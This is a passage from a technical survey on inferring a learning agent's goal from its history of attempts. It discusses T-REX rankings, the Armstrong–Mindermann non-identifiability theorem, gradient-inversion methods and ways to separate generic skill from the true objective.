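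However, extending the line between two sets of weights only continues whatever differs between them, which may not be an improvement. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) applied the method to two versions of a model that had learned to write code with different tolerances for slow programs. Beyond one end of the line, fewer programs ran out of time or memory but more gave wrong answers, and beyond the other end the reverse happened. The share of problems solved stayed nearly flat until the model's output broke down at extreme distances.

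Wang and colleagues limited the errors by alternating between real training and extrapolation. With 20 steps of real training for every 100 extrapolated ones, a model needed 180 real steps to reach the same accuracy on AIME 2024 as 1,100 steps of ordinary training. The real steps correct the direction before the errors grow too large. But real steps require the true reward and access to the learner's weights, and the observer of the block robot has neither.

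## Why have rewards learned from progress worked in experiments?

Tien and colleagues found that rewards that ranked recorded behaviour almost perfectly led to poor policies. But when Brown and colleagues tested T-REX in 2019, most of the new policies beat the best behaviour in the learner's history, even when the ranking used only the order of the attempts. If rewards learned from progress consist mostly of generic skill, the success of these policies needs explaining.

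### Robots ranked by time

Brown and colleagues tested ranking by time on three simulated robots: HalfCheetah, the one-legged Hopper and the four-legged Ant. Each robot's goal was to move forward as fast as possible without falling. The table shows how far forward the robots travelled, in the simulator's units. Higher stages include better demonstrations. The T-REX figures are averages over 25 runs.

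| Robot and stage | Best demonstration | T-REX, ranked by time | T-REX, ranked by return | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah 1 | 12.52 | 51.39 | 46.90 | 7.39 |
| HalfCheetah 2 | 44.98 | 54.90 | 61.56 | 8.42 |
| HalfCheetah 3 | 89.87 | 154.67 | 143.40 | 26.28 |
| Hopper 1 | 3.70 | 10.66 | 15.13 | 8.09 |
| Hopper 2 | 5.40 | 11.41 | 10.10 | 10.99 |
| Hopper 3 | 7.95 | 11.17 | 15.80 | 12.63 |
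| Ant 1 | 1.56 | 5.55 | 4.93 | 0.95 |
| Ant 2 | 54.64 | 1.28 | 7.34 | 5.84 |

When demonstrations were ranked by time, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight cases. HalfCheetah went four times as far as its best demonstration at stage 1. At stage 3, it went more than three-quarters as far as an agent trained on the true reward (199). Ranking by return gave no clear advantage, since each ranking did better in four cases.

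The results for Ant were poor. Its success at stage 1 means little, because the distance varied widely between runs (standard deviation 5.86) and an agent trained on the true reward reached 182. At stage 2 the policy travelled 1.28, compared with 54.64 for the best demonstration. Ranking by return also failed there, so the time order can't be the only cause of the failure.

The researchers also helped the learned reward by adding a penalty on joint torque by hand and using true returns to choose which attempts were poor enough to include. The demonstrators, which were trained with PPO, probably also improved steadily enough for the two rankings to be similar. In a separate test on Hopper, the researchers swapped neighbouring trajectories in the ranking, and T-REX performed well until about 15 per cent of pairs were in the wrong order. In the block robot's invented history, the later attempt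 has fewer red blocks in 24 per cent of early–late pairs, so T-REX might do worse with a learner like that.

### Atari games ranked by score

For the Atari games, Brown and colleagues ranked 12 demonstrations per game by their true scores, so these results are weaker evidence about what an observer could learn from only the order of the attempts. Each T-REX figure is the best of three training runs. The last column shows results for a policy trained to copy the demonstrations.

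| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,335.7 | 568 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221.3 | 13 |
| Enduro | 84 | 586.8 | 8 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 |
| Pong | −6 | −2.0 | −21 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,345.8 | 150 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747.3 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,032.5 | 88 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games, but three of those wins are poor evidence that the learned reward captured the goal. In Pong, the policy still lost to its opponent on average, and the reward favoured long games that neither side clearly won or lost. In Q*bert, the reward was a poor guide to the true score, and the policy succeeded by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board. In Beam Rider, a reward just for staying alive did better than T-REX in the later D-REX experiments.

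The results for Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders are more convincing. T-REX beat both the best demonstration and the survival reward on all four games. Its learned reward also tracked the true score on play much better than the play it was trained on.

T-REX scored zero on Hero, a game that involves finding a way through a maze, blowing up walls and rescuing people. PPO had reached 13,235 when trained on the true score, so the game was not too hard for the training algorithm. T-REX also fell short of the best demonstration on Montezuma's Revenge and Ms Pacman when it learned from human novices. All three games require players to navigate mazes and balance several objectives. A reward for generic skill would probably do badly on such games, but so would any reward network that failed to learn a complicated goal.

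The later *Bayesian REX* method, from *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020), used the same 12 demonstrations per game and also beat the best one on all five games tested. It trained its features partly on the ranking and partly on tasks that need no knowledge of the goal, such as predicting the next screen or the time between two screens. The combination worked better than either part alone. Features of movement and elapsed time can therefore help a learned reward, at least when true scores supply the ranking.

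### Did the rewards capture the goal?

Brown and colleagues made attention maps to see what the Atari rewards depended on. They covered one small patch of the screen at a time and measured how much the predicted reward changed. In Breakout, the predicted reward depended most on the remaining bricks and somewhat on the ball and paddle. In Enduro, a racing game, it depended on the player's car, the edges of the road and the car the player was passing. In Pong, it depended mainly on the ball.

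These are all relevant to the games, but the maps can't show that the reward captured the goal. They record the size of each change but not its direction, so a reward for hitting the ball and a penalty for hitting it could produce the same map. The Pong map looks sensible even though the Pong reward favoured indecisive games. Most objects in these games matter for survival as well as the score.

The screens with the highest and lowest predicted rewards are better evidence, because they show a direction. For Space Invaders, the highest-scoring screen showed every alien destroyed, which no demonstration had achieved. The lowest-scoring screen showed the start of a game, with every alien still alive. Destroying aliens earns points, so this reward included a goal-specific feature and extended it beyond the history. This counts against any version of the thesis in which such rewards contain only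 generic skill.

The accurate predictions for better play don't show whether the learned reward captures the game's goal or only skill. Better players usually have both more skill and higher scores, so a reward for skill alone would also rise with the true score. To separate the two, researchers would need skilled trajectories with low scores, such as those of an expert pursuing another goal in the same game.

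### Did goal and skill coincide?

The task for all three robots was to move forward quickly without falling. Balance, coordinated legs and consistent movement all contribute directly to this, so a reward that favoured them would produce good results even if it contained little else.

HalfCheetah, where Tien and colleagues found an exception to their failures, supports this explanation. With 780 comparisons, the learned reward wrongly preferred its own policy to one trained on the true reward. With 7,140, it scored the two about equally, and its own policy reached 86 per cent of the other's true return. With 52,326, it clearly preferred the better policy. (Its own policy then did worse, at 36 per cent, which they attribute mainly to reinforcement learning failing to optimise the reward.)

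They point out that forward speed makes up almost the whole goal and is one of the network's inputs. Their itch-scratching task had no such input at first. Its true reward combines contact, movement and force, and more data and larger networks didn't produce a policy that could scratch. Performance improved greatly when they added an input that directly indicated a successful scratch.

Even so, goal and skill did not coincide completely for HalfCheetah. It could also have learned to run backwards, so the T-REX reward had to learn from the history to favor running forwards, which it did. Forward speed rises a lot relative to its noise, so the result is consistent with the algebra of the ranking loss. But here a goal-specific feature dominates the main direction of improvement.

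Ant's failure doesn't show that its reward captured walking skill without the goal. Ant can walk in any direction, while HalfCheetah and Hopper can move only forwards or backwards, so a reward that favoured walking in general might produce a policy that walks well but goes the wrong way. But Ant's final position at stage 2 hardly varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.28, which suggests that it barely moved. The torque penalty also favours barely moving.

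### Is removing noise enough?

A policy can also beat its demonstrator by making the same choices with fewer random mistakes. In the D-REX example, the demonstrator usually picks the right action but needs five right actions in a row to bin a block, so it succeeds on 33 per cent of attempts. A copy that always takes the demonstrator's most common action succeeds every time, without inferring a goal.

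Zhang, Zhu and colleagues demonstrated this with chess in *Transcendence* (2024). They trained language models to predict the next move in games between people rated below a chosen level. The models weren't given the players' ratings or rewarded for winning. At a low *temperature*, which makes a model choose its most probable move more often, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a rating of about 1500.

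An exact copy of a group of players provably can't beat the best of them, because its expected result is the group's average. Lowering the sampling temperature changes this by acting like a majority vote among the players. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, this raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of only 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in some positions, and avoiding a blunder at a critical moment can decide a game.

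But a third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass those players. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 is like a noisy version of one rated 1500, but that the same isn't true between 1500 and 2000. In support of this, they found less variety in the moves when the training data included stronger players.

The demonstrators' mistakes must also differ. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on text from simulated experts with independent errors. With 100 experts who each knew only 20 per cent of the facts, the model answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly. If the experts had shared misconceptions, a majority vote would have repeated them. T-REX's demonstrations for each robot came from a single learner, whose attempts probably shared many errors, so removing noise should help less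 than it did in chess.

The robot results give mixed support to this explanation. The policy that T-REX trained on HalfCheetah's stage 1 demonstrations crawled much as the demonstrator did, only faster, as we might expect if it had removed wasted movement. Hopper also supports the explanation, because GAIL, an imitation method that receives no ranking, beat the best demonstration at all three stages and went farther than time-ranked T-REX at stage 3. T-REX's success there is therefore weak evidence that the ranking revealed the goal. Brown and colleagues write that time-ranked T-REX did better than GAIL everywhere except on Ant's second stage, but their own figures contradict this.

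On the other hand, the policy trained to copy the demonstrations did worse than the best demonstration in every robot and Atari case. Simple copying was not enough, though this policy had little data and had to guess the demonstrator's actions. Removing noise also can't explain the trick that T-REX's policy found in Q*bert, because no demonstration contained it. For the robots, an easy control would be to run the demonstrator's best saved policy with its randomness switched off. If HalfCheetah then travelled about 50 instead of 12.5, removing noise would be enough to explain the stage 1 result.

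### Newer work on ranked recordings

TROFI, from 2025, adds controls that the T-REX experiments lacked. It trains policies by *offline* reinforcement learning, which uses only stored recordings and no new attempts. Sestini and colleagues tested the reward learned from recordings ranked by true return, and compared it with the true reward, a constant reward and a random one. The table shows average normalised scores.

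| Reward used in training | Running, hopping and walking | 3D game | Hand control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the ranking | 84.8 | 34.5 | 10.7 |
| True reward | 82.7 | 34.4 | 10.3 |
| Constant | 36.3 | 33.1 | 1.9 |
| Random | 25.0 | 17.5 | 3.2 |
| None (copying the recordings) | 48.6 | 33.8 | 58.9 |

For running, hopping and walking, the learned reward was far better than a constant or random one, so it must have contained useful information. In the 3D game, however, a constant reward did nearly as well as the true one, so that result is weak evidence of what the learned reward captured. On most of the hand-control tasks, both the learned and the true reward failed, so the training algorithm was probably the problem.

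A constant reward can be enough to train a good policy. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that offline methods often produce good policies from rewards that are zero, random or the negative of the true reward. These methods avoid actions whose consequences the recordings don't cover. If recordings of bad attempts end early, for instance because the robot fell, a policy that stays within the recordings for a long time also avoids falling. The policy can therefore learn a generic skill from the data without help from the reward. For this reason, Li and colleagues recommend testing offline methods with wrong rewards.

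Training on TROFI's learned reward sometimes produced higher scores than training on the true reward, for example 80.3 versus 59.3 on one set of Hopper recordings. A learned reward can't be closer to the goal than the true reward. Sestini and colleagues found that the learned reward made future returns easier for the training algorithm to predict, and that rescaling the true reward also improved a policy's performance. For each task, they also tried several amounts of ranked data and reported TROFI's best result. A high score is therefore an imperfect measure of how well a reward captures the goal.

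TROFI is also a weak test of extrapolation, because its training method penalises actions that differ from the recorded ones. This penalty probably protects it from the failures that Tien and colleagues found.

Other work from 2026 also relies on someone who can judge the behaviour. Kim and colleagues replace the ranking with a stated limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal. Kharyal and colleagues use ratings, which they either simulate from true returns or collect from eight people. Each person rated 100 clips of one or both of two simulated robots. Policies trained on the human ratings did almost as well as those trained on simulated ratings, although people often gave different ratings to clips with similar returns.

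To simulate ratings, Kharyal and colleagues stored an agent's trajectories as it learned, so they could have ranked the same data by time. Neither they nor Sestini and colleagues did so, and the 2019 robot experiments still appear to be the most direct test of ranking by time.

### A runner with a target speed

The robot experiments can't separate the three explanations well, because a faster run was always a better one. The robot would run faster whether the reward captured the goal or just favoured more of whatever had increased. Removing noise could also make it run faster, up to a point.

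Testing a running robot with a target speed would give a clearer answer. Suppose the robot's true reward is highest at exactly 2 metres per second, and its average speed rises from 0 to 1.5 over its history. An observer ranks later attempts above earlier ones, learns a reward from that ranking and uses it to train a new policy. If the learned reward captured the goal, the new policy should settle at about 2 metres per second. If it only favoured more speed, the policy should run much faster than that and score badly on the true reward. If the benefit comes only from removing noise, the policy should stay closer to the speeds in the history but run more steadily.

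The second outcome seems most likely with T-REX. Every faster attempt in this history is also a later one, so nothing in the ranking indicates that the robot aims to stop at 2. A robot trying to run as fast as possible could have produced the same history, and the same learned reward would then look like a success.

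## Can the observer separate intent from generic skill?

More recordings of the same kind wouldn't distinguish the runner with a target speed from one that wants to run as fast as possible. More generally, an observer can't infer an agent's goal from any amount of behaviour without assuming something about how the agent turns its goal into behaviour.

### Every reward fits every history

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model an agent as a reward function R and a *planner* p. The planner turns the reward into a policy and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the policy, p(R), and has to infer both R and p from it.

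For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that policy when given that reward function. This is true because one such planner ignores the reward and always produces that policy. So even an observer who can predict an agent's behavior perfectly can't rule out any reward function from that behavior alone.

Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together, and show that this preference doesn't help. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to generate the policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy. Some useless pairs are almost as simple as the policy. One combines a reward of zero with a planner that ignores rewards. Another combines a reward for whatever the agent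 does with a planner that always takes the most rewarding action.

The opposite of the true goal is also about as simple as the goal itself. If a planner that tries to maximise R fits the behaviour, so does one that tries to *minimise* its reward when given −R, and the two minus signs add very little code. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the explanation a sensible person would choose is more complex than the useless ones, because it must specify all the agent's biases.

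These results depend on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the right answer is the shortest program. They also assume that the planner is completely unknown. An engineer who built the block robot's learning algorithm knows a good deal about its planner, while someone watching a child knows much less about the child's.

### What a history adds

The theorem also applies to a learner's history. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their setting covers behaviour that depends on everything that has happened so far, because the state can include the past. The block robot's whole development, from its first attempt to its latest, then counts as one policy. That policy fits both a robot that wants red blocks in the bin and gets better at putting them there, and a robot that wants to keep them out and gets worse at it.

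Most observers would dismiss the second robot because they assume that learners improve. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of belief a *normative assumption*. It concerns what the agent values or what counts as rational, and observation alone can't establish it. For a learner, the assumption rules out both the reversed goal and the zero reward.

But it doesn't rule out that the robot cares only about precision, since precision improved too. To reject that explanation, the observer has to know how much precision *would have* improved under each possible goal, which requires an assumption about how the robot learns.

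### Working backwards from learning steps

If the learner follows the gradient of its return in small steps, its features change by Δ = αGω, where ω is its reward weights and G records how far features depend on the same parameters. An observer who knows G can undo the multiplication:

$$\omega = \frac{1}{\alpha}\,G^{-1}\Delta$$

In the example of the arm with two parameters, precision rose by 3 and the red-block count by 2. With α set to 1,

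$$G^{-1}\Delta = \frac{1}{9}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -3 \\ -3 & 9 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The observer recovers the true goal exactly, with no weight on precision, even though precision changed more. To do this here, the observer needs to correct Δ with G⁻¹, which accounts for how easily each feature moves. The ranking loss instead corrects Δ with Σ⁻¹, which accounts for how noisy each feature is.

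Ramponi and colleagues derive a version of this formula for a learner whose policy parameters the observer can see. If J is the table of sensitivities at step t and δ is the change in the parameters, their estimate is

$$\hat{\omega} = \left(\sum_t \alpha_t^2 J_t J_t^{\top}\right)^{-1}\sum_t \alpha_t J_t\,\delta_t$$

The matrix in brackets is a sum of the G matrices along the history. When the observer has only trajectories, the LOGEL algorithm first fits a policy to the actions at each stage. It estimates J from the same trajectories, then alternates between estimating the learning rates and the reward weights until both converge.

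The test of the formula used a grid with five kinds of region, worth −3, −1, −5, 7 and 0 points. When the observer knew the policies and had enough trajectories to estimate J accurately, it recovered the weights from a single learning step. With only five short trajectories per step, it needed several steps.

LOGEL also found good rewards for two simulated robots, Reacher and Hopper, from learning steps 10 to 20, although a new policy learned more slowly on the Reacher reward. But the researchers chose the features, and Hopper had only two: the distance moved since the previous step and the size of the motor commands. With only those features, LOGEL had little chance of wrongly inferring that balance or smoothness was the goal, so this is weak evidence that it would separate intent from skill when the observer doesn't know which features matter.

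### When the inversion fails

The calculation becomes fragile when two goals would produce nearly the same history. Suppose one unit of attraction to red raises the red-block count by only 0.1 instead of 1. Then

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 3 \\ 3 & 1.01 \end{pmatrix}$$

A robot that earns one point per red block now changes by (3, 1.01). A robot that earns a third of a point per unit of precision, and nothing for red blocks, changes by (3, 1). If the observer underestimates the first robot's rise in red blocks by 1 per cent, the formula returns the second robot's goal. With the original G, an error of 0.01 would have moved the estimate only from (0, 1) to about (0.003, 0.99).

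Ramponi and colleagues' error bound reflects this. It is inversely proportional to the smallest eigenvalue of the estimated matrix, which measures how much the matrix stretches the direction it stretches least. That eigenvalue is 0.89 for the original G and 0.009 for the new one, so the bound is about a hundred times larger. Observing more learning steps doesn't remove the part of the error that comes from poor estimates of J, though that part made no visible difference in their experiments.

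The suggested fix for a nearly singular matrix is a penalty on large weights, which makes the calculation stable but not necessarily accurate. If attraction to red has no effect, the penalised solution still gives precision three times as much weight as red blocks, whatever the strength of the penalty. This happens because the penalty favours the smallest weights that explain the history, and a feature that moves easily needs only a small weight. The usual fix for an uninformative history therefore brings back the bias towards generic skill.

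Assuming the wrong learning rule misleads the observer in a similar way. Suppose the robot's optimiser changes steadiness four times as fast as a plain gradient step would, while attraction to red changes at the normal rate. Precision then rises by 12 and red blocks by 5. An observer who assumes plain gradient learning infers ω = (1, 1) and concludes that the robot values precision as much as red blocks.

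The method tolerated some errors of this kind. On the grid, LOGEL recovered the weights of learners that used three other algorithms, including Q-learning, which improves its estimates of action values instead of following a policy gradient. These problems were small and required no motor skill, so the results don't show what would happen with a robot arm whose optimiser favours some parameters.

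*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) drops the assumption that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The observer groups neighbouring trajectories into bundles, fits one policy to each bundle, and then trains a neural network to produce rewards that would explain the change in policy parameters from each bundle to the next. Larger bundles give more data per policy but mix more versions of the learner, so the best size depends on how fast the learner changes.

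The experiment used a 7-by-7 grid with a goal in one corner and 15 trajectories per bundle. A policy trained on the learned reward scored 57.8 on average, compared with 57.5 for one trained on the true reward. The observer also had to guess the size of the learner's network. Halving the number of hidden units made no difference, but doubling it cut the score to 46.9. The first 750 of 5,000 trajectories were enough to show the rough shape of the reward. The estimates were least certain in squares the learner rarely visited.

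### Inferring values from choices

Jacq and colleagues work backwards from a different learning rule. Their learner performs *soft policy improvement*: each new policy is a Boltzmann policy based on the action values under the old one, where those values include a bonus for staying random. If π₁ and π₂ are consecutive policies, a reward that explains the step is

$$\bar{r}(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\ln \pi_2(a|s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_1 \,\Vert\, \pi_2)\big]\Big)$$

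The KL term measures how much the policy changed in the state s′ that follows the action. For a decision with no later consequences, γ is zero and the reward is the log-probability of each action under the new policy, divided by β. If the block robot reaches for red with probability 0.7 and chooses each of three other options with probability 0.1, the reward for red is 1.95/β higher than the reward for each of the others. A more decisive robot would show a larger gap, but the order of the options would stay the same. Decisiveness therefore affects only the scale of the reward and is never rewarded as a goal in itself.

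Jacq and colleagues first gave the observer exact knowledge of the learner's policies before and after one improvement on a small grid. The learner started at random, with a score of −19.7, and reached 0.72 after the improvement. An agent trained on the reward the observer recovered scored 5.68, the highest possible. The observer could therefore infer the whole task from a single improvement on random behaviour, even though the learner was still doing badly.

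They then gave the observer only 1,000 recorded actions per stage, an incorrect value of β, and learners that often didn't follow the assumed rule:

| How the learner improved | Learner's best score | Observer's score |
|---|---|---|
| Soft policy iteration (the assumed rule) | 4.18 | 4.68 |
| Soft value iteration | 3.59 | 4.73 |
| Q-learning | 3.99 | 3.65 |
| Random steps towards the best policy | 1.76 | 3.95 |

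The observer did better than the learner in three cases and slightly worse with Q-learning. The method can tolerate some mistakes about the learning rule.

The results on simulated robots are harder to interpret. On a scale where the learner's first observed policy scores 0 and its last scores 1, the observer scored 1.54 on Reacher, 1.40 on HalfCheetah and 1.53 on Ant. But its policy started as a copy of the learner's latest behaviour, and its reward network also started from imitation, so copying accounts for part of these scores. On Hopper it scored −0.99, far worse than the learner's first policy. Jacq and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that Hopper often fell over early in training and stayed on the ground, and that the method wrongly inferred that lying there was one of the learner's goals.

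These three papers show that modelling the learner can produce useful rewards, but none of their experiments included a feature such as precision and checked that its recovered weight was close to zero. The claim that modelling the learner removes generic skill from the reward therefore still rests mostly on the algebra.

### How little can the observer assume?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues study an observer who copies the learner's latest action in each state. This observer needs the learner only to be *no-regret*, meaning that the learner's average shortfall shrinks to zero. In a single repeated decision with rewards between 0 and 1, the observer's total shortfall exceeds the learner's by at most 1. With many states, the extra shortfall is at most the number of states.

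However, the observer can't always recover the values of the rewards. A learner that chooses red every time from the start has no regret if red is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0, but it also has no regret if all the options are worth the same. No method can tell these cases apart, so any estimate of the rewards must be badly wrong in at least one of them.

The observer can learn more if the learner is a Boltzmann learner with a known, fixed β and its reward estimates converge fast enough. The total error in those estimates may keep growing, but only more slowly than a fixed power of time below 1. The observer then counts how often the learner has taken each action, takes the logarithm of each count and divides by β.

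Suppose that reaching for red is worth 1, pushing the pile is worth 0.5 and two other options are worth 0, with β = 1. If the robot acts at random for 100 steps and then follows the correct Boltzmann policy for 900, the counts imply values of about 0.90 and 0.44 for the first two options. After another 9,000 steps under that policy, they imply 0.99 and 0.49. These figures ignore chance variation in the counts. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the effect of early mistakes on the estimate eventually disappears, though the estimate is poor when the learner rarely takes some actions.

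Neither strategy ranks late behaviour above early behaviour. Copying uses only the latest action in each state, and averaging gives the same answer whatever the order of the history. Generic skill enters a T-REX reward through the contrast between late and early attempts, so a method that doesn't use this contrast avoids the problem. But copying can't improve on the learner, and averaging treats a rise in decisiveness as larger differences in value because it assumes β never changes.

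Related work studies *bandits*, in which a learner chooses repeatedly among options with unknown average payoffs. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) proves that any observer's accuracy is limited by how much the learner explores. A learner that quickly settles on the best option performs well but reveals little about the others. For a known family of learners that favour options they are still uncertain about, the paper gives estimators that reach this accuracy limit and converge on the true rewards. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) assumes only that the learner belongs to a broad family of no-regret algorithms. Its observer aims to infer the learner's beliefs about the payoffs, since actions alone can't show whether those beliefs are right.

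### Matching attempts for skill

An observer who wants to keep using T-REX could instead compare only attempts that match in decisiveness, precision and coverage, so that generic skill can't explain their order.

Matching attempts on generic skill works if someone who knows the goal ranks them, but it can fail badly if they are ranked by time. At the Gaussian optimum, matching removes the generic differences between two attempts but leaves the weight on red blocks unchanged. That weight was about −4.4 when precision and the red-block count had a within-stage correlation of 0.3. The observer would then conclude from carefully matched pairs that the robot dislikes putting red blocks in the bin.

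Matched pairs would also be very rare, since only about one early–late pair in 90,000 has an early attempt as precise as the late one. The observer could compare neighbouring attempts instead, but their order is only weak evidence of which is better.

Deleting precision from the record has the opposite effect, raising the red-block weight to +5, because the model can no longer compare the count with the count expected from the robot's precision. Decisiveness and coverage still dominate the reward until the observer deletes them too. In this example, leaving generic skill out of the model works much better than controlling for it.

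Tien and colleagues tested deletion on their simulated robots. In Reacher, they removed the inputs that don't affect the true reward, such as joint angles and joint speeds. Without joint speed as an input, a network can't directly reward an arm for spinning. Performance improved greatly when they removed these inputs, and declined almost linearly with the number they left in.

Deleting distractors didn't help with feeding, where the main error involved the spoon's position relative to the mouth, an input the researchers couldn't remove because it matters to the task. Itch scratching still failed without the distractors.

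Removing an input that matters can sharply reduce success. In a separate feeding experiment, success fell from 97 to 4 per cent when the reward network had no information about what happened to the food. The new policy brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99 per cent of the time without that information, so it mattered for learning the reward but not for doing the task.

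An observer who doesn't know the goal therefore can't safely delete inputs. For example, deleting precision from the block robot's record is right if the robot's goal is to put red blocks in the bin, but wrong if it is practising surgery.

### Penalties and better questions

Another approach is to keep the new policy close to the behaviour that the reward network was trained on. Tien and colleagues trained a classifier to tell recorded states and actions from those the new policy produced, and penalised the policy when the two looked different. They tried four strengths of penalty. None helped, and performance got worse, apparently because the policy exploited errors in the classifier as well as in the reward. They had trained the classifier in advance and didn't update it, so a better version might work. But any such penalty also limits how far the policy can go beyond the history, and going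 beyond the history was the reason for learning a reward.

They also tried correcting the learned reward during training. In each of 50 rounds, they took 10 trajectories from the newest policy, compared them with each other and with the old data, and continued training the reward and the policy. The learned reward ranked new pairs very accurately, yet the policies remained poor. The test was preliminary, but every label came from the true reward, so an observer of an unknown learner would start from a worse position. Replacing the noisy expert's trajectories with checkpoints from a learning agent hadn't helped on Reacher either.

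In one comparison, label errors caused performance to fall as more data was added, even though fewer than 3 per cent of the labels were wrong. A ranking by time could contain far more errors than that.

In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) choose the comparisons more carefully. They build six small grid tasks with misleading clues. In some, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves and becomes calm when the agent stops. Successful agents stop at the goal, so calm water predicts success, and a reward network may learn to assign high reward to calm water anywhere.

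The IMPEC method maintains several versions of the reward and picks the recorded trajectory whose rank would most reduce the disagreement among them. A judge then places this trajectory in a single ordered list, with ties allowed. Each placement implies a comparison with every other trajectory on the list, so a few placements produce many labels.

Chen and colleagues found that IMPEC had a higher average score than standard preference learning on all six tasks when both used the same number of questions. In a task with lava to avoid, it scored 17.7 against 8.7. The differences on two tasks were tiny, and the statistical evidence was modest, with five runs per method. The gains came mainly from fewer runs in which the reward favoured the misleading clue. But IMPEC can choose only among existing trajectories, so it can't help if the water is calm only at the goal.

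Moya, Matlia and colleagues' 2026 work on ties in preference data suggests a more direct question for the judge, which is whether two attempts are equally good. Suppose both attempts put two red blocks in the bin and differ only in that one is smooth and the other jerky. If the judge calls them equal, a linear reward must give precision zero weight. Two more ties, for decisiveness and coverage, would leave only the weight on red blocks. This is an efficient way to make the reward ignore generic skill, but it needs a judge who knows what the robot is for.

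### Learners with known goals

An observer without a judge could watch other learners. In the example with blue blocks, one learning step changes precision, red blocks and blue blocks by (3, 2, 1) for the red-block robot and by (3, 1, 2) for the blue-block robot. Subtracting the second from the first gives (0, 1, −1), which removes precision. The result isn't quite the red-block robot's goal, because it penalises stacking blue blocks, which that robot doesn't care about.

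If the observer can train robots with goals of its own choosing, it can do better. A robot rewarded only for precision changes by (9, 3, 3). Together with the other two robots, this gives every column of G:

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 3 & 3 \\ 3 & 2 & 1 \\ 3 & 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Now suppose that an unknown robot changes by (1.5, 1.5, 0). Solving Gω = (1.5, 1.5, 0) gives ω = (0, 1, −0.5), so the robot wants red blocks in the bin, doesn't care about precision, and dislikes stacking blue blocks. A steadier robot would normally have stacked more blue blocks, so the lack of change shows that it was avoiding them. Someone looking only at the changes would probably conclude that it values precision and red blocks equally and doesn't care about blue ones.

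The observer can do this calibration without access to the unknown robot's parameters, but the robots must have the same body, starting policy and learning rule, and their learning steps must be small. These conditions are realistic for software agents and some robots, but hardly possible for people. The experiment proposed earlier, which trains many learners on different goals in the same environment, would supply the data to test the calibration.

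### Changing the task or the payoff

An observer who can interact with the learner can also separate skill from goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' impossibility result applies to an observer who only watches. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove that a principal who can send signals to learners in a repeated game, and pay them according to their actions, can learn every player's payoffs to any desired precision. This holds whatever no-regret algorithms the players use, and the number of rounds needed grows only polynomially with the size of the game.

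Suppose the block robot is the only learner, and reaching for red is worth 1 to it while reaching for blue is worth 0. A payment of 0.9 for blue won't change what it learns to do, but a payment of 1.1 will. The payment at which it switches equals the difference in value. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026) searches for these differences in games with several players, using further payments to hold the other players' actions nearly fixed while it measures one player's payoffs. The results determine each player's payoffs up to a constant.

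The observer could also separate means from ends by offering extra reward. Suppose the observer clears the table and rewards the robot for moving jerkily. If smooth movement matters to the robot only because it helps with red blocks, a tiny reward should be enough to make it move jerkily. If the robot values smoothness for its own sake, it will need a larger one. But the learner has to treat the extra reward as part of its own, so the observer needs access to the robot's reward signal.

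Changing the task requires less access. In the hardest case for the inversion, the robot can change only its steadiness. One unit of steadiness raises precision by 3 and the red-block count by 1. A robot that earns one point per red block therefore raises steadiness by 1, and so does a robot that earns a third of a point per unit of precision. Because these two rewards produce exactly the same behavior, G has no inverse.

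The observer now swaps in heavy blocks that make the arm shake, so that becoming steadier means lifting fewer of them. One unit of steadiness still raises precision by 3 but lowers the red-block count by 1. The robot that wants red blocks now *reduces* its steadiness by 1, while the robot that wants precision raises it by 1 again. Adding the two tasks together in Ramponi and colleagues' formula gives, for the first robot,

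$$\begin{pmatrix} 18 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

which is its true goal. Neither task identifies the goal alone, but the two together do. A long history could have the same effect without any intervention if the learner reaches a point where more skill starts to get in the way of its goal.

Even this test depends on the robot learning by following its gradient. A robot whose goal is precision but which moves against its gradient whenever the blocks are heavy would behave identically, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem guarantees that some explanation of this kind will always fit.
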